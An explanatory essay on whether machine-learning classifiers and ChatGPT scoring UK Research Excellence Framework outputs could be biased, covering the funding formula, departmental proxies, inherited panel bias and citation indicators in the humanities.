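# Bias and fairness when machine learning scores research outputs

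## How research outputs are scored and what would count as bias

Automated research assessment uses software to estimate the quality grade that expert reviewers would give a piece of research. The software may be a statistical model fitted to past expert grades, or a general language model such as ChatGPT given the grading criteria as instructions. Expert reviewing takes a lot of time, and funders have looked into whether machines could do part of it. The fairness question is whether machine scoring would put some universities, disciplines, genders or kinds of research at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

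Most of the evidence comes from the United Kingdom. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, carried out what they call the first full-scale evaluation of AI for a national research assessment, at the request of the country's four higher-education funding bodies. The evaluation was an experiment, and human panels still award the official grades. The next exercise will not use AI in assessment either, according to *Notes arising from UoA33 subject association meetings March 2026* (2026) from MeCCSA, the UK association for media and cultural studies.

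### From submission to money

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's periodic expert assessment of university research. It replaced the Research Assessment Exercise, ran in 2014 and 2021, and will next publish results in December 2029. Its results guide about £2 billion of public funding a year, according to REF 2029 (2025). A university makes a separate submission in each subject area where it is active. The 34 subject areas, called units of assessment, fall under four main panels: medicine, health and life sciences; physical sciences, engineering and mathematics; social sciences; and arts and humanities. In 2021, 157 institutions made 1,878 submissions, and the panels had 900 academics and 220 users of research (REF 2021).

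Panels judge the outputs, the impact of the research outside universities, and the environment in which people do it. Outputs made up 60% of the result in 2021 and will make up 55% in 2029. An output is any published or publicly available product of research, and REF 2021 lists performances, exhibitions, software and patents alongside books and articles. Universities submitted 185,594 outputs in 2021. About 82% were journal articles, and the automated-scoring experiments on REF data cover only articles, so their findings do not carry over to monographs or exhibitions.

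Each unit has its own sub-panel of experts, who grade the outputs by peer review. Sub-panels differ in how closely they match readers to outputs. Dix, in *Output Evaluation*, writes that fewer than a fifth of the outputs he read for the 2014 computing sub-panel were in his core area, and that a typical output had at best one expert reader and two non-experts. The sub-panel spread its expertise this widely on purpose, so that an algorithm could later normalise the grades. Other panels, he writes, put far more weight on matching readers to subjects. In 2021, reviewers in 11 of the 34 units, mostly in medicine and science, could also consult citation counts, while the rest were told to ignore them. The REF told all reviewers not to use journal impact factors, which measure how often a journal's articles are cited on average.

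Reviewers assess originality, significance and rigour, and award a star grade. A 4* output is world-leading, and a 3* output is internationally excellent but, according to REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*, falls short of the highest standards. Below these are 2* (recognised internationally), 1* (recognised nationally) and unclassified. Adjectives mark the boundaries between grades. Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria* describes 4* originality as "outstandingly novel" and 3* originality as "significantly novel", and only a reader who knows the field well can judge where one ends and the other begins. The four main panels did not agree on shared quality definitions until November 2026, as REF 2029 (2026) announced. A 4* in history and a 4* in physics have therefore come from different people using somewhat different criteria.

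The grades then go into a quality profile, which gives the share of the submission at each star level, and the profile determines the money. For England, UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* sets out the formula that the national research funder uses:

quality score = 4 × (share at 4*) + 1 × (share at 3*)

UKRI multiplies this by the number of research staff, a subject cost weight between 1.0 and 1.6, and a London weight of up to 1.12. Thelwall and colleagues express the same ratio in percentages, counting a 4* article as 100%, a 3* article as 25%, and anything lower as 0%.

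Departments with similar average grades can receive quite different funding. A department with 40% of its outputs at 4*, 40% at 3* and 20% at 2* has an average grade of 3.2 and a quality score of 2.0. A department with everything at 3* has an average of 3.0 but a quality score of 1.0, so it gets half as much money per researcher. Confusing 1* with 2* therefore doesn't affect funding, while confusing 3* with 4* changes an article's value fourfold. Thelwall and colleagues merged everything below 3* into one class because few articles are graded below 2*, and those that are earn the same as a 2*.

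UKRI sets aside a fixed part of the budget for each main panel and divides it among departments in proportion to their scores, so a department that gains from a change of scorer takes money from others under the same panel. If a machine scored physics too highly, chemistry and engineering departments would lose money, but history departments, which fall under a different main panel, would not. The amount of money moved by a given scoring error may also change, because the formula is under review. One analyst quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs* (2025) estimated that funding only 4* work would move about £50 million a year to the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive universities.

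### Two kinds of automated scorer

Researchers train a classifier on articles that experts have already graded. They turn each article into a list of features, and an algorithm searches for combinations of features that go with each grade. The fitted model then predicts grades for new articles and estimates how likely each prediction is to be right. Thelwall and colleagues had provisional REF 2021 grades for 148,977 articles and used about 1,000 features for each. These included the article's citations, adjusted for its field and year, the journal's name and citation rate, the authors' track record, and words and short phrases from the title, abstract and keywords. None of these features assesses the argument or the methods, so the classifier estimates the panel's likely grade from characteristics that tend to accompany that grade.

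A language model can score articles without graded examples. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, used scores that ChatGPT produced from each article's title and abstract, with the REF's quality criteria adapted as instructions. ChatGPT assessed originality, significance and rigour and returned a grade from 1* to 4*, without seeing the authors' names. Answers vary from one run to the next, so researchers often take an average; *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) used 30 runs for each article. Even after averaging, the scores have a different mean from the REF panel's grades and a much narrower spread, so Kousha and Thelwall use only their order. They rank the articles in a unit by ChatGPT score and again by REF grade, convert both ranks to percentiles, and subtract the REF percentile from the ChatGPT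 percentile. An article at the 70th percentile for ChatGPT and the 55th for the REF has a rank gain of 15.

### Error, bias and score shift

Suppose that every output has a correct grade. Thelwall and colleagues call any departure from it an *error*, and a systematic departure for a group of articles a *bias*. Random errors largely cancel out in a department with several hundred outputs, but by chance they can leave a department with ten outputs well above or below its correct average. A bias does not cancel out, however many articles the group has.

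A *score shift* is the change in a group's average grade when a machine score, or a score based on citations, replaces the expert grade. Unlike error and bias, it needs no correct grade to compute, and so it is what the studies report. Its relation to bias takes one line:

average(machine − panel) = average(machine − correct) − average(panel − correct)

The shift in a group's scores when a machine replaces the panel is the machine's bias minus the panel's bias. Researchers can measure the shift but neither of the biases. If a group's scores drop by 0.1, the machine may have marked the group down unfairly by 0.1, the panel may have favoured it by 0.1 and the machine corrected this, or both may have been unfair by different amounts. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that no score shift, whatever its size, can show that the machine introduced a bias rather than corrected one. In their examples,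 a machine might undo a sub-panel's gender bias or its favouritism towards certain institutions, or it might introduce a preference for research with strong citation figures.

A shift of zero is just as ambiguous, because it could come from two fair scorers or from a machine that perfectly reproduces a panel's prejudice. The problem is worst for the trained classifier, because the fitting procedure rewards agreement with past grades and cannot distinguish good reasons for a grade from bad ones. Better training therefore brings the shifts closer to zero whether or not the panel was fair. A language model has not been fitted to past grades in this way, so its agreement with a panel is a little more informative, although its training on academic writing also exposes it to academic opinion about what counts as important work.

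The REF offers little help in establishing the correct grade some other way. Sub-panels do not explain individual grades, outsiders do not know who read which output, and universities cannot appeal. Thelwall and colleagues point out that this makes it very hard to know how far a topic, a method or an institution's name influenced the readers. Asking new experts to grade the articles again would only add another set of opinions, and reviewers disagree with each other.

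Researchers can test for bias without knowing a paper's correct grade by giving a language model the same paper several times and changing only the author's name. Any consistent difference in score is then a direct effect of the name. These experiments cannot detect indirect effects, for example when a scorer marks down interview studies in a field where women conduct more of them.

A scorer could be right about most articles and still treat a small specialist institution unfairly because it handles that institution's kind of research badly. Thelwall and colleagues consider a system that disadvantages some institutions undesirable, however accurate it is overall. Nobody can check for bias by disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation, because the REF does not hold the necessary personal data linked to outputs.

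### The departmental proxy

Measuring score shifts requires the panel's grades for individual outputs, which no longer exist. Sub-panels needed these grades only to build each submission's profile. According to REF 2021's *FAQs*, the REF team destroyed them once the profiles were complete, because they are personal data and data-protection principles do not allow an organisation to keep such data longer than it needs them. A UKRI contract had let Thelwall and colleagues use the grades to test experimental approaches to technology-assisted assessment. Some academics objected strongly to the deletion. Chris Chambers, a neuroscientist at Cardiff University who also studies how science works, said in Research Professional News's *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs* that it had hampered evidence-based decisions about the next REF. Steven Hill,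 the chair of the REF steering group, has since outlined in Research Professional News how the 2029 grades might stay available to researchers, either for a limited time or in a secure data environment.

Later studies have had to choose between small sets of articles with individual quality scores, often under 100 articles from a single field, and large sets with a substitute for those scores. The usual substitute is the departmental proxy. Researchers calculate the average grade from a department's published profile and assign it to every article the department submitted. In the department described above, which averaged 3.2, the best and worst articles would both count as 3.2.

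This is less hopeless than it sounds. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) gives the condition under which the proxy works: within one unit, and in the absence of bias, a scorer that correlates better with the departmental averages also correlates better with the underlying grades. The proxy can therefore show which of two scorers is closer to the panel. The size of the correlation is another matter. If a machine's score depends on the department only through the quality of the articles, then, roughly,

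corr(machine, department average) = corr(machine, article grade) × corr(article grade, department average)

The last term is the square root of the share of the variation in grades that lies between departments. If, for illustration, a tenth of the variation lay between departments, the term would be about 0.32. A machine that reproduced every panel grade exactly would then have a correlation of only 0.32 with the proxy. A correlation of 0.2 would be rather good, since it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.63 with the real grades. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* treats this term as the theoretical maximum and estimates it for each unit. ChatGPT's correlations almost always fell below it.

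Correlations between citations and grades increase when researchers average both by university. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) warns that these correlations do not support conclusions about single articles.

Specialisation is a more serious problem than weak correlations because it can mislead about the direction of an effect. If one medical department runs clinical trials and averages 3.4, while another does interview research and averages 3.0, a scorer that simply favours trials will agree well with the proxy, even if it cannot tell a good trial from a poor one. If the averages were swapped, the same scorer would agree poorly with it. Kousha and Thelwall list specialisation and weakened correlations as the proxy's two weaknesses.

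The proxy is also flawed for comparing groups of authors, because it gives everyone in a department the same grade and so removes any difference the panel saw between colleagues. Suppose a panel gave the women's articles in a department an average of 3.1 and the men's 3.3, in equal numbers. The proxy puts both at 3.2. A machine that matched the panel on every article would then wrongly appear to have lowered the women's scores by 0.1 and raised the men's by 0.1.

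Kousha and Thelwall suggest that departmental averaging may have reversed one of their results. They found slightly higher citation impact for articles with male first authors in 21 of the 34 units, whereas an earlier study that had the individual grades found that women gained slightly when citation-based scores replaced them. Averaging may explain the disagreement, but the earlier study measured the gain over the panel's grade, while Kousha and Thelwall measured citation impact itself, and this difference alone may be enough to explain it.

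*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) is the one direct check on using departmental averages as a proxy for individual scores. It compared samples of 500 articles per unit, which had individual scores, with 39,832 articles from the six health and life-science units, which had only departmental averages. The two sets led to equivalent conclusions about how quality scores correlate with the complexity of the abstract, measured by reading level and sentence length. The check covers only writing style in one family of subjects. Nobody has shown that the proxy is as reliable for comparing men with women, or one kind of research with another, where specialisation can do the most harm.

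## What a model learns from past panel grades

For about two months in early 2022, Thelwall and colleagues trained classifiers on the panels' grades for individual articles. Those grades no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The report came out in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and work on automated scoring has since moved largely to language models. The experiment is still the best evidence on how past grades shape a model, because the researchers could compare the classifiers' predictions with the real grades and see which words were associated with each grade.

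### The REF2021 experiment

The 148,977 articles with provisional grades came from every university except the team's own, Wolverhampton. The team found 134,215 of them in Scopus, a commercial database of academic journals. The missing articles were less likely to have the top grade, 4* (25%, against 35% of those in Scopus). The team then removed 184 articles with a grade of zero, which seemed to be mostly anomalies such as ineligible outputs. After it also removed duplicates of articles that several co-authors had submitted to the same unit, 122,331 remained.

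The team also dropped articles from 2019 and 2020, which had had little time to collect citations, and articles with abstracts under 500 characters, many of which were letters or guidelines. Both cuts made the task easier, so the main results describe the remaining 84,966 articles, which are the ones a classifier handles best.

Each article had 1,000 inputs. The first nine were:

- its citation score;
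- the numbers of authors, institutions and countries behind it;
- how many articles the first author had published in the period, and how well cited they were;
- the citation record of the best-cited member of the team;
- its length in pages;
- the reading difficulty of its abstract.

The citation score adjusts for field and year:

citation score = ln(1 + citations) ÷ average of ln(1 + citations) in the same field and year

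A citation score of 1 is average in any subject. The logarithm stops a few very highly cited papers from dominating the average. The tenth input was the journal's average citation score. The other 990 were journal names and words or short phrases from the title, abstract and keywords. The team chose them from hundreds of thousands of candidates with a chi-squared test, which measures how unevenly a word is spread across the grades. The inputs did not include authors' names, genders or universities.

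The team mostly picked inputs that earlier studies had linked to citations. Kousha and Thelwall (2024) reviewed such studies in *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles* and found that they rarely contain evidence of cause and effect. For example, papers with many authors tend to get more citations, but adding authors to a paper may not improve its quality.

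The team tried 32 algorithms. Random forests and two versions of gradient boosting did best, all of which combine a hundred or more decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. One tree might check whether an article's citation score is above some threshold, then whether its journal's score is above another, and predict 4* for articles that pass both tests. The algorithm searches for the questions and thresholds that best separate the grades in the training data. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their predictions. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors.

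The team trained a separate model for each unit on a random half of its articles, predicted the grades of the other half and counted how many matched the panel's. They did this ten times with different random halves and averaged the results. Training on only a quarter or a tenth of the articles lowered accuracy slightly. Pooling all the units under a main panel lowered it substantially, despite the much larger training set, which suggests that the features of highly graded articles differ between subjects. Word counts and figure counts from the full texts did not help either, perhaps because the team could get usable full texts for only 43% of the articles.

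### Accuracy by subject

The best classifiers matched the panel's grade for 72% of articles in chemistry and in economics. Accuracy was also above 65% in clinical medicine, public health, agriculture, earth sciences, physics and mathematics. It was lowest in education, at 46%.

These percentages look better than they are. Giving every article the most common grade would be right between 42% and 59% of the time, depending on the unit and year. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, the peer-reviewed account of the experiment, therefore measure how far a classifier improves on that baseline:

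accuracy above the baseline = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A value of 0 means that the classifier is no better than the constant guess, and 1 means that it gets every grade right. Chemistry had the highest value, 0.42, which implies a baseline of about 52%. Only seven units reached 0.3. Mathematics did not, despite its high raw accuracy, because more than half of its articles had the same grade. Values were very low throughout the arts and humanities and in most of the social sciences.

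Correlations between the predicted and actual grades of single articles vary just as widely:

| Unit of assessment | Articles, 2014–18 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 |
| Economics | 1,083 | 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 2,314 | 0.51 |
| Business and management | 7,535 | 0.35 |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 |
| Education | 2,081 | 0.26 |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 |
| Art and design | 665 | 0.03 |

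Units with more articles tended to have better classifiers, but engineering had more than eleven times as many articles as economics and a correlation about half as high. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the differences also arise because citations indicate quality better in medicine and the physical sciences than elsewhere, and because specialists in some subjects agree more about what good work looks like. High-energy physicists largely agree, partly because they have to share expensive equipment. In much of the humanities, a paper's grade may depend on whether anyone on the panel works on something similar. The researchers argue that a classifier has no agreed grade to predict for such a paper.

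The researchers also examined 500 articles that the classifier had graded confidently but wrongly, all from the five most predictable units. They lacked the expertise to be sure what had gone wrong, but they suggested some possible reasons. Panels seemed to respect certain kinds of work that few people cite, such as medical ethics, which a classifier would tend to mark down. A classifier would also tend to overrate large clinical trials with negative results, which panels may have marked down for lack of impact. Panels might also give lower grades to research about poorer countries or a single small place. A classifier can't easily learn to mark down narrow local studies, because most place names are too rare for it to pick up, so its "error" on these studies might be fairer than the panel's grade.

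### Words that went with high and low grades

Nearly all of the strongest associations between words and grades involved writing style. The word "we" appeared in over 72% of 4* articles and in under 44% of 1* and 2* articles. Phrases such as "here we show" were also associated with high grades, while "study", "paper", "this article" and "was" were associated with low ones. Among the words about method, "randomly assigned", "primary outcome" and "adverse events", all typical of clinical trials, were associated with high grades.

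A classifier could rely heavily on the word "we". Fewer than 28% of 4* articles lack it, compared with more than 56% of 1* and 2* articles, so its absence cuts the odds that an article is 4*, rather than 2* or below, by at least half. Some of this difference probably comes from pooling all the subjects, since the sciences may both use "we" more and receive more 4* grades. But the word was also among the strongest signals within many individual units.

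Panels presumably do not reward pronouns, and Thelwall and colleagues think that the style words mostly reflect the house styles of prestigious journals. For example, the word "funding" was associated with high grades in medicine, at least partly because the *Lancet* journals put funding details in their abstracts. The team tried to build a more responsible classifier that left out journal names and journal citation rates. The UK's main research funder has signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, under which institutions should not judge individual articles by the journal they appear in. The team gave up because the classifier could get much the same information from the wording of the abstracts.

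Words about content raise harder questions of fairness. In medicine, health and the social sciences, mentions of interviews and thematic analysis (looking for recurring themes in what people say or write) tended to go with lower grades. "Education" and "students" went with lower grades across the whole data set, and research on university teaching did poorly in several units. Thelwall and colleagues speculate that some academics who lacked time for a full study in their own field submitted small studies of their own students. It's also possible that the studies were good and the panels undervalued them. Thelwall and colleagues leave the same two possibilities open for interview research, and the grades alone cannot show which is right.

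Two studies of departments' submissions to REF 2021 found that grades were related to the topics and methods of the research submitted. *Psychology and research assessment in the United Kingdom* (Inglis, Foster and colleagues, 2025) used a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to sort the contents of 9,691 articles into 33 topics. The mix of topics in a department's submission explained a large part of the variation in departments' average grades. Departments that submitted a lot of qualitative research tended to get lower grades, even though the chair of the sub-panel had said publicly before the exercise that it recognised such research as a key approach. In an earlier study by the same group, *British education research and its quality*, topics explained 84.1% of the variation between education departments. Interview studies were more common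 in submissions that did less well, while large-scale analyses of existing data were more common in those that did better.

Inglis and colleagues had only departmental averages, so their result does not prove that the interview studies themselves received low grades. A department with many interview studies might have done weaker work of other kinds. The word associations make that explanation less likely, because they come from the grades of individual articles. Neither kind of evidence shows why the grades were low, and the education study warns against causal conclusions.

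If interview studies received lower grades in the past, a classifier trained on those grades can learn to mark them down, whether the panels were biased or the studies were weaker. Suppose the panels were fair and interview studies were weaker on average. A panel member who read an unusually careful interview study could still give it a 4*. The classifier would lower the study's predicted chance of a 4* because the abstract mentions interviews, and it has no input that measures how carefully the researchers did them.

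### Loss of accuracy on later years

To test whether a classifier would work on articles from later years, Thelwall and colleagues also trained models on half of the articles from 2014 and used them to predict grades for the other half and for articles from every year up to 2020. Accuracy stayed level or fell slightly for the next two to four years and then clearly fell.

The fall in the last few years is probably due in part to the newest articles having few citations. The researchers attribute the earlier, slower decline to changes in journals, topics and standard methods. Their example is "Covid-19", which might have been a sign of highly valued research in 2020 but could be a sign of obsolete research by the end of the next exercise. Numerical inputs also change in meaning. As teams get larger, an author count that once suggested an ambitious project may become ordinary.

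They concluded that it would not be practical to use the REF 2021 models in a later exercise. Panel members would have to read and grade a large share of the new articles to train the classifier before it could predict any grades. It would then pick up the new panel's preferences instead of the old panel's.

### What language models have changed

ChatGPT can score research without the extensive graded examples that Thelwall and colleagues presumed it would need when they suggested trying it in 2023. According to *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), its scores correlate positively with a proxy for REF grades in all fields, most strongly in the health and physical sciences and most weakly in the arts and humanities. The trained classifier did well and badly in roughly the same subjects, but its correlation was too small to distinguish from zero in seven of the nine arts and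 humanities units that had a classifier. The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable, since one uses the grades of single articles and the other uses departmental averages. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* reports that, in most fields, two versions of ChatGPT agree with expert judgement better than citation-based indicators, which were the trained classifier's most important inputs.

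A language model can score papers without a panel first grading thousands of articles, and it can score papers too new to have been cited. But its scores don't necessarily come from a careful reading. ChatGPT's scores agree with expert grades about equally well whether it receives the full text or only the title and abstract, and *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* concludes from this that the scores are guesses based on patterns.

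Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, score articles from 15 health and life-science journals. Articles that used "we" tended to score higher, and articles about students, patients or questionnaires tended to score lower. Nobody had fitted this model to REF grades, so researchers cannot trace any bias in its scores to a known set of grades the way they could with the classifier.

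### How a classifier inherits bias

A trained classifier estimates how often the panel gave each grade to articles with similar inputs. If the panel graded a group unfairly, the estimates will be unfair to that group too. Thelwall and colleagues write that, in subjects with rival schools of thought, a model would learn and repeat one school's prejudices if only that school had members on the panel.

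A classifier that isn't given group membership can still copy an unfair gap between groups, because its other inputs may partly reveal the group. Suppose groups A and B each submit 100 papers of equal quality, and the panel gives 4* to 40 of A's papers and 30 of B's, an unfair gap of 10 percentage points. A certain word, such as the name of a research method, appears in 20 of A's papers and 80 of B's. Within each group, the panel gives 4* equally often to papers with and without the word. If a model predicts each paper's chance of a 4* only from whether it contains the word, it learns from these grades to predict 32% for papers with the word and 38% for papers without it. Its average prediction is then 36.8% for A's papers and 33.2% for B's, so it reproduces 3.6 points of the 10-point gap.

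Among the 100 papers with the word, 8 of A's (40% of 20) and 24 of B's (30% of 80) have a 4*, which makes 32%. Among the 100 papers without it, 32 of A's and 6 of B's have one, which makes 38%. These are the model's estimates, and the averages for the two groups are:

A: 0.2 × 32% + 0.8 × 38% = 36.8%

B: 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 38% = 33.2%

The model keeps 3.6 points of the 10-point gap. If the word had appeared in 10 of A's papers and 90 of B's, it would have kept 6.4. It would have kept none of the gap if the word had been equally common in both groups, and all of it if the word had identified the group perfectly. A thousand inputs usually reveal more about the group than one word. For instance, the first author's publication count is a clue to career stage, and words in the abstract are clues to method. Adding inputs to make a classifier more accurate can therefore also make it reproduce more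 of the panel's unfairness.

The model still puts B 3.6 points behind an equally good group. But B's share of 4* grades rises from 30% under the panel to 33.2% under the model, so a researcher who could see only this score shift might wrongly report that the model favours B. The real experiment found a shift towards weaker departments and no systematic shift by gender or for interdisciplinary work, but none of these results shows whether the classifiers had inherited a bias.

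The model also spreads the unfairness to new people. A's 20 papers with the word had a 40% chance of a 4* from the panel but have a 32% chance from the model, only because they resemble B's papers. The chance for B's 20 papers without the word rises from 30% to 38%. If A's papers had really been better, the same arithmetic would have removed 6.4 points of a deserved lead.

So far the model has given probabilities. The classifiers in the REF experiment gave each article only its most likely grade, which can change the gap greatly. Suppose that every paper in the example without a 4* has a 3*. The chance of a 4* is 32% with the word and 38% without it, so 3* is always more likely and every paper gets a 3*. This removes the unfair gap, but the model also misses all 70 of the 4* grades that the panel awarded.

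If the panel is more generous and gives 4* to 55 of A's papers and 45 of B's, the gap is still 10 points. The chance of a 4* is now 47% for papers with the word and 53% for papers without it, so the most likely grade is 3* for papers with the word and 4* for the rest. The classifier therefore gives 4* to 80 of A's papers and 20 of B's, a gap of 60 points. With the same number of staff in each group, A would receive about 13% more than B under England's funding formula using the panel's grades, and more than twice as much using the classifier's. Adding up the probabilities, instead of counting each paper's most likely grade, would keep the gap at 3.6 points in both cases.

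## Citation indicators and the humanities

Citations were among the trained classifier's most important inputs, and the classifier did worst in the arts and humanities. Humanities articles collect few citations, and those citations are a weaker guide to a panel's judgement. Researchers correct for low citation rates by comparing each article with others from the same field and year. This correction makes the averages of different fields equal, but it cannot make citation counts a better guide to a panel's judgement.

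### What normalising does to a citation count

The usual correction is the citation score that the classifier used, which is ln(1 + citations) divided by its average for the field and year. Adding 1 keeps uncited articles in the calculation, since zero has no logarithm. If the average of ln(1 + citations) in a certain year is 0.69 for history articles and 1.52 for medical articles, a history article with 3 citations scores ln(4) ÷ 0.69, or about 2.0. A medical article with 20 citations scores ln(21) ÷ 1.52, which is also about 2.0, so the two count as equally successful.

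A history article's score is much less stable than a medical article's. Going from 1 citation to 2 raises a history article's score by about 0.6, while going from 20 to 21 raises a medical article's by about 0.03. Even if both articles start at a score of 2.0, one more citation adds about 0.32 in history, ten times as much as in medicine. A citation from a friend, or one the database missed, can therefore make a real difference to a historian but almost none to a medical researcher.

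Small counts also produce ties. Here are ten invented articles from each field, with citation counts that give the averages above:

| Field | Citations of ten articles | Average of ln(1 + citations) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 9 | 0.69 |
| Medicine | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 13, 20 | 1.52 |

Seven of the ten history articles score either 0 or 1.0, so citations cannot rank those with the same score. In medicine, only two articles tie. Dividing the history scores by 0.69 brings their average to 1 but does not break any of the ties.

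The score also depends on how a database sorts articles into fields. Scopus mostly does this by journal. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* gives the example of the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, which Scopus lists under both acoustics and a miscellaneous arts and humanities category. One of the journal's articles, on a signal-processing technique, had 99 citations. Such articles raise the category's average and so lower the scores of the humanities articles in it. If a tenth of the articles in the invented history field were acoustics papers with 99 citations each, the average would rise from 0.69 to about 1.08, and the score of the history article with 3 citations would drop from 2.0 to 1.3.

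Normalising also doesn't correct for differences within a field. Suppose half of the history articles are statistical studies, with an average of 1.0, and half are archival studies, with an average of 0.38. The field's average is still 0.69, so a typical statistical study scores 1.45 and a typical archival study 0.55, even if the two are equally good. The researchers who compared citations with REF 2021 grades warn of this problem for qualitative research in fields that mix methods.

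### How well citations match panel grades

The argument for using citations is that scholars cite the work that influenced them, so citation counts measure influence. They also cite work for background, to disagree with it, or because they know the author. These other motives may average out in large sets of articles, but there may be less influence to measure in the humanities, because scholars there have less need to build directly on each other's results. REF panels also grade originality and rigour, which citations probably reflect less well than influence.

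After REF 2014, England's higher-education funding council compared panel grades with the citation counts of 19,580 articles published in 2008. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, summarise the results, in which the strongest and weakest correlations were:

| Unit of assessment, REF 2014 | Correlation of citations with grades |
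|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.7 |
| Biological sciences, chemistry, physics | 0.6 |
| Art and design; music, drama, dance and performing arts | 0 |
| Classics, philosophy | −0.1 |
| Theology and religious studies | −0.2 |

Normalising for field made little difference to the correlation, which was still 0.6 in clinical medicine and physics and zero or slightly negative in classics, theology, English and the performing arts.

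The negative correlations do not show that panels marked down well-cited humanities work. Some of the humanities samples were tiny, and one correlation was based on about 15 articles. In a sample that small, two unrelated quantities will often have a correlation as large as 0.3 in either direction, and occasionally one above 0.5. The comparison also left out most humanities articles because they lacked a DOI, the identifier used to match an article to its citation record.

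In a larger sample of 87,739 REF 2021 articles from 2014 to 2018, *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* found a positive correlation between normalised citations and grades in all 34 units. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, with the highest in chemistry. The evidence ruled out a zero correlation in every unit except classics (70 articles) and theology (124). So citations are probably not completely irrelevant in the humanities, at least for broad subject areas.

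The relationship between citations and quality is still very weak in the humanities. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that two quantities have in common, so a correlation of 0.57 corresponds to about a third of the variation and a correlation of 0.1 to 1%. It isn't clear what explains the 1%. Citations may sometimes reflect real influence in the humanities, or the humanities units may contain some articles that resemble scientific papers. The modern languages unit, for instance, may include computational linguistics, where citations could be related to quality, alongside literary scholarship, where they may not be. In that case citations would help to grade only the least typical work in the unit.

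Even where citations work well, they don't determine the grade of a single article. The researchers looked at the 25 articles with the highest normalised citation counts in each unit and found no unit where all 25 had a 4*, though seven came close.

### Turning citations into grades

Italy has used citations to award grades directly. In its national assessment of research from 2004 to 2010, known as the VQR, panels put a journal article into one of four classes by comparing its citations with three thresholds for its field, and into one of four classes by its journal's impact factor. The two classes together determined whether the article received a grade or went to reviewers. An article in the same class on both counts received the grade for that class, while one with many citations in a little-cited journal, or the reverse, went to reviewers.

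Italy applied this rule only to journal articles, and mainly in the natural and life sciences, engineering, mathematics, computer science and economics, which publish in English-language journals. The humanities kept peer review. This avoided the worst of the problems above, but it meant grading different subjects by different methods.

Thelwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened in the UK if citations had replaced the panels everywhere, including the humanities. They used 73,612 articles from 2014 to 2017, so that each had at least three years to collect citations, and then went through the following steps for each unit:

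1. They calculated each article's field-normalised citation score.
2. They ranked the unit's articles by this score.
3. They set three cut-off points so that each grade had the same share of articles as the panel had given it. If the panel had awarded 5% 1*, 10% 2*, 45% 3* and 40% 4*, the top 40% of articles by citations received a simulated 4*, the next 45% a 3*, and so on.
4. They broke ties at random.

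They then repeated the exercise using the average citation score of each article's journal instead of the article's own score. They used the simulated grades to calculate score shifts by department, by the first author's gender and for interdisciplinary work.

The simulation keeps the panel's share of each grade in every unit, so it cannot show a whole subject gaining or losing. In history, for example, only the distribution of grades among historians would change. Any real system would need a similar adjustment, because raw ChatGPT scores or citation counts would favour some subjects over others, and the REF's funding formula pays for 4* work in every subject.

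Random tie-breaking matters most where citations are scarce. If the panel gave 4* to four of the ten invented history articles, the articles with 9, 3 and 2 citations would get a simulated 4*, and so would one of the three articles with a single citation, chosen at random. Under England's funding formula, that article would earn four times as much as each of the other two, if they got a 3*.

Where citations carry almost no information about quality, the simulated grades are close to random. Random grades drawn with the shares in step 3 would match the panel's for 37.5% of articles (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.45² + 0.40²), and an article the panel graded 4* would have a 40% chance of keeping that grade. Random grades don't favour any group, so a gender comparison in such a unit could show a difference close to zero even though most of the grades were wrong. A small gender difference in the humanities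 is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than the same result in chemistry.

### Missing articles and missing books

The models also had less humanities data to learn from. The 2022 machine-learning experiment started with 227 articles in classics and 17,929 in engineering. It kept only articles from 2014 to 2017 that were in Scopus, which left 57 in classics and 10,738 in engineering. In engineering, 60% of the articles remained, about what one would expect from keeping four of the seven years. In classics, only 25% remained, so more than half of the articles from those four years seem to have been lost for other reasons, probably poor coverage in Scopus.

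The ten arts and humanities units supplied 3,832 articles to the simulation, between 5% and 6% of the total. Averaging over a department can make a weak indicator more useful, but the weaker the indicator, the larger the department needs to be. The classics articles came from 17 universities, an average of just over three each, compared with 122 per university in engineering.

Small numbers also make it harder to train a classifier. In a unit with 120 articles, training on a random half leaves 60 examples for 1,000 inputs. Some words will correlate with high grades in those articles by chance, and 60 examples are too few to separate them from words that would also correlate with high grades in other articles. But small numbers do not explain everything, since law had slightly more articles than economics and a far weaker classifier.

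Thelwall and colleagues told the funding bodies that the predictions "probably have no value" in 18 of the 34 units, including all ten in the arts and humanities, where the classifiers beat the baseline by less than 10 percentage points. If the REF had used the classifiers only where they worked, almost all the reviewers' time saved would have been in medicine, science and economics.

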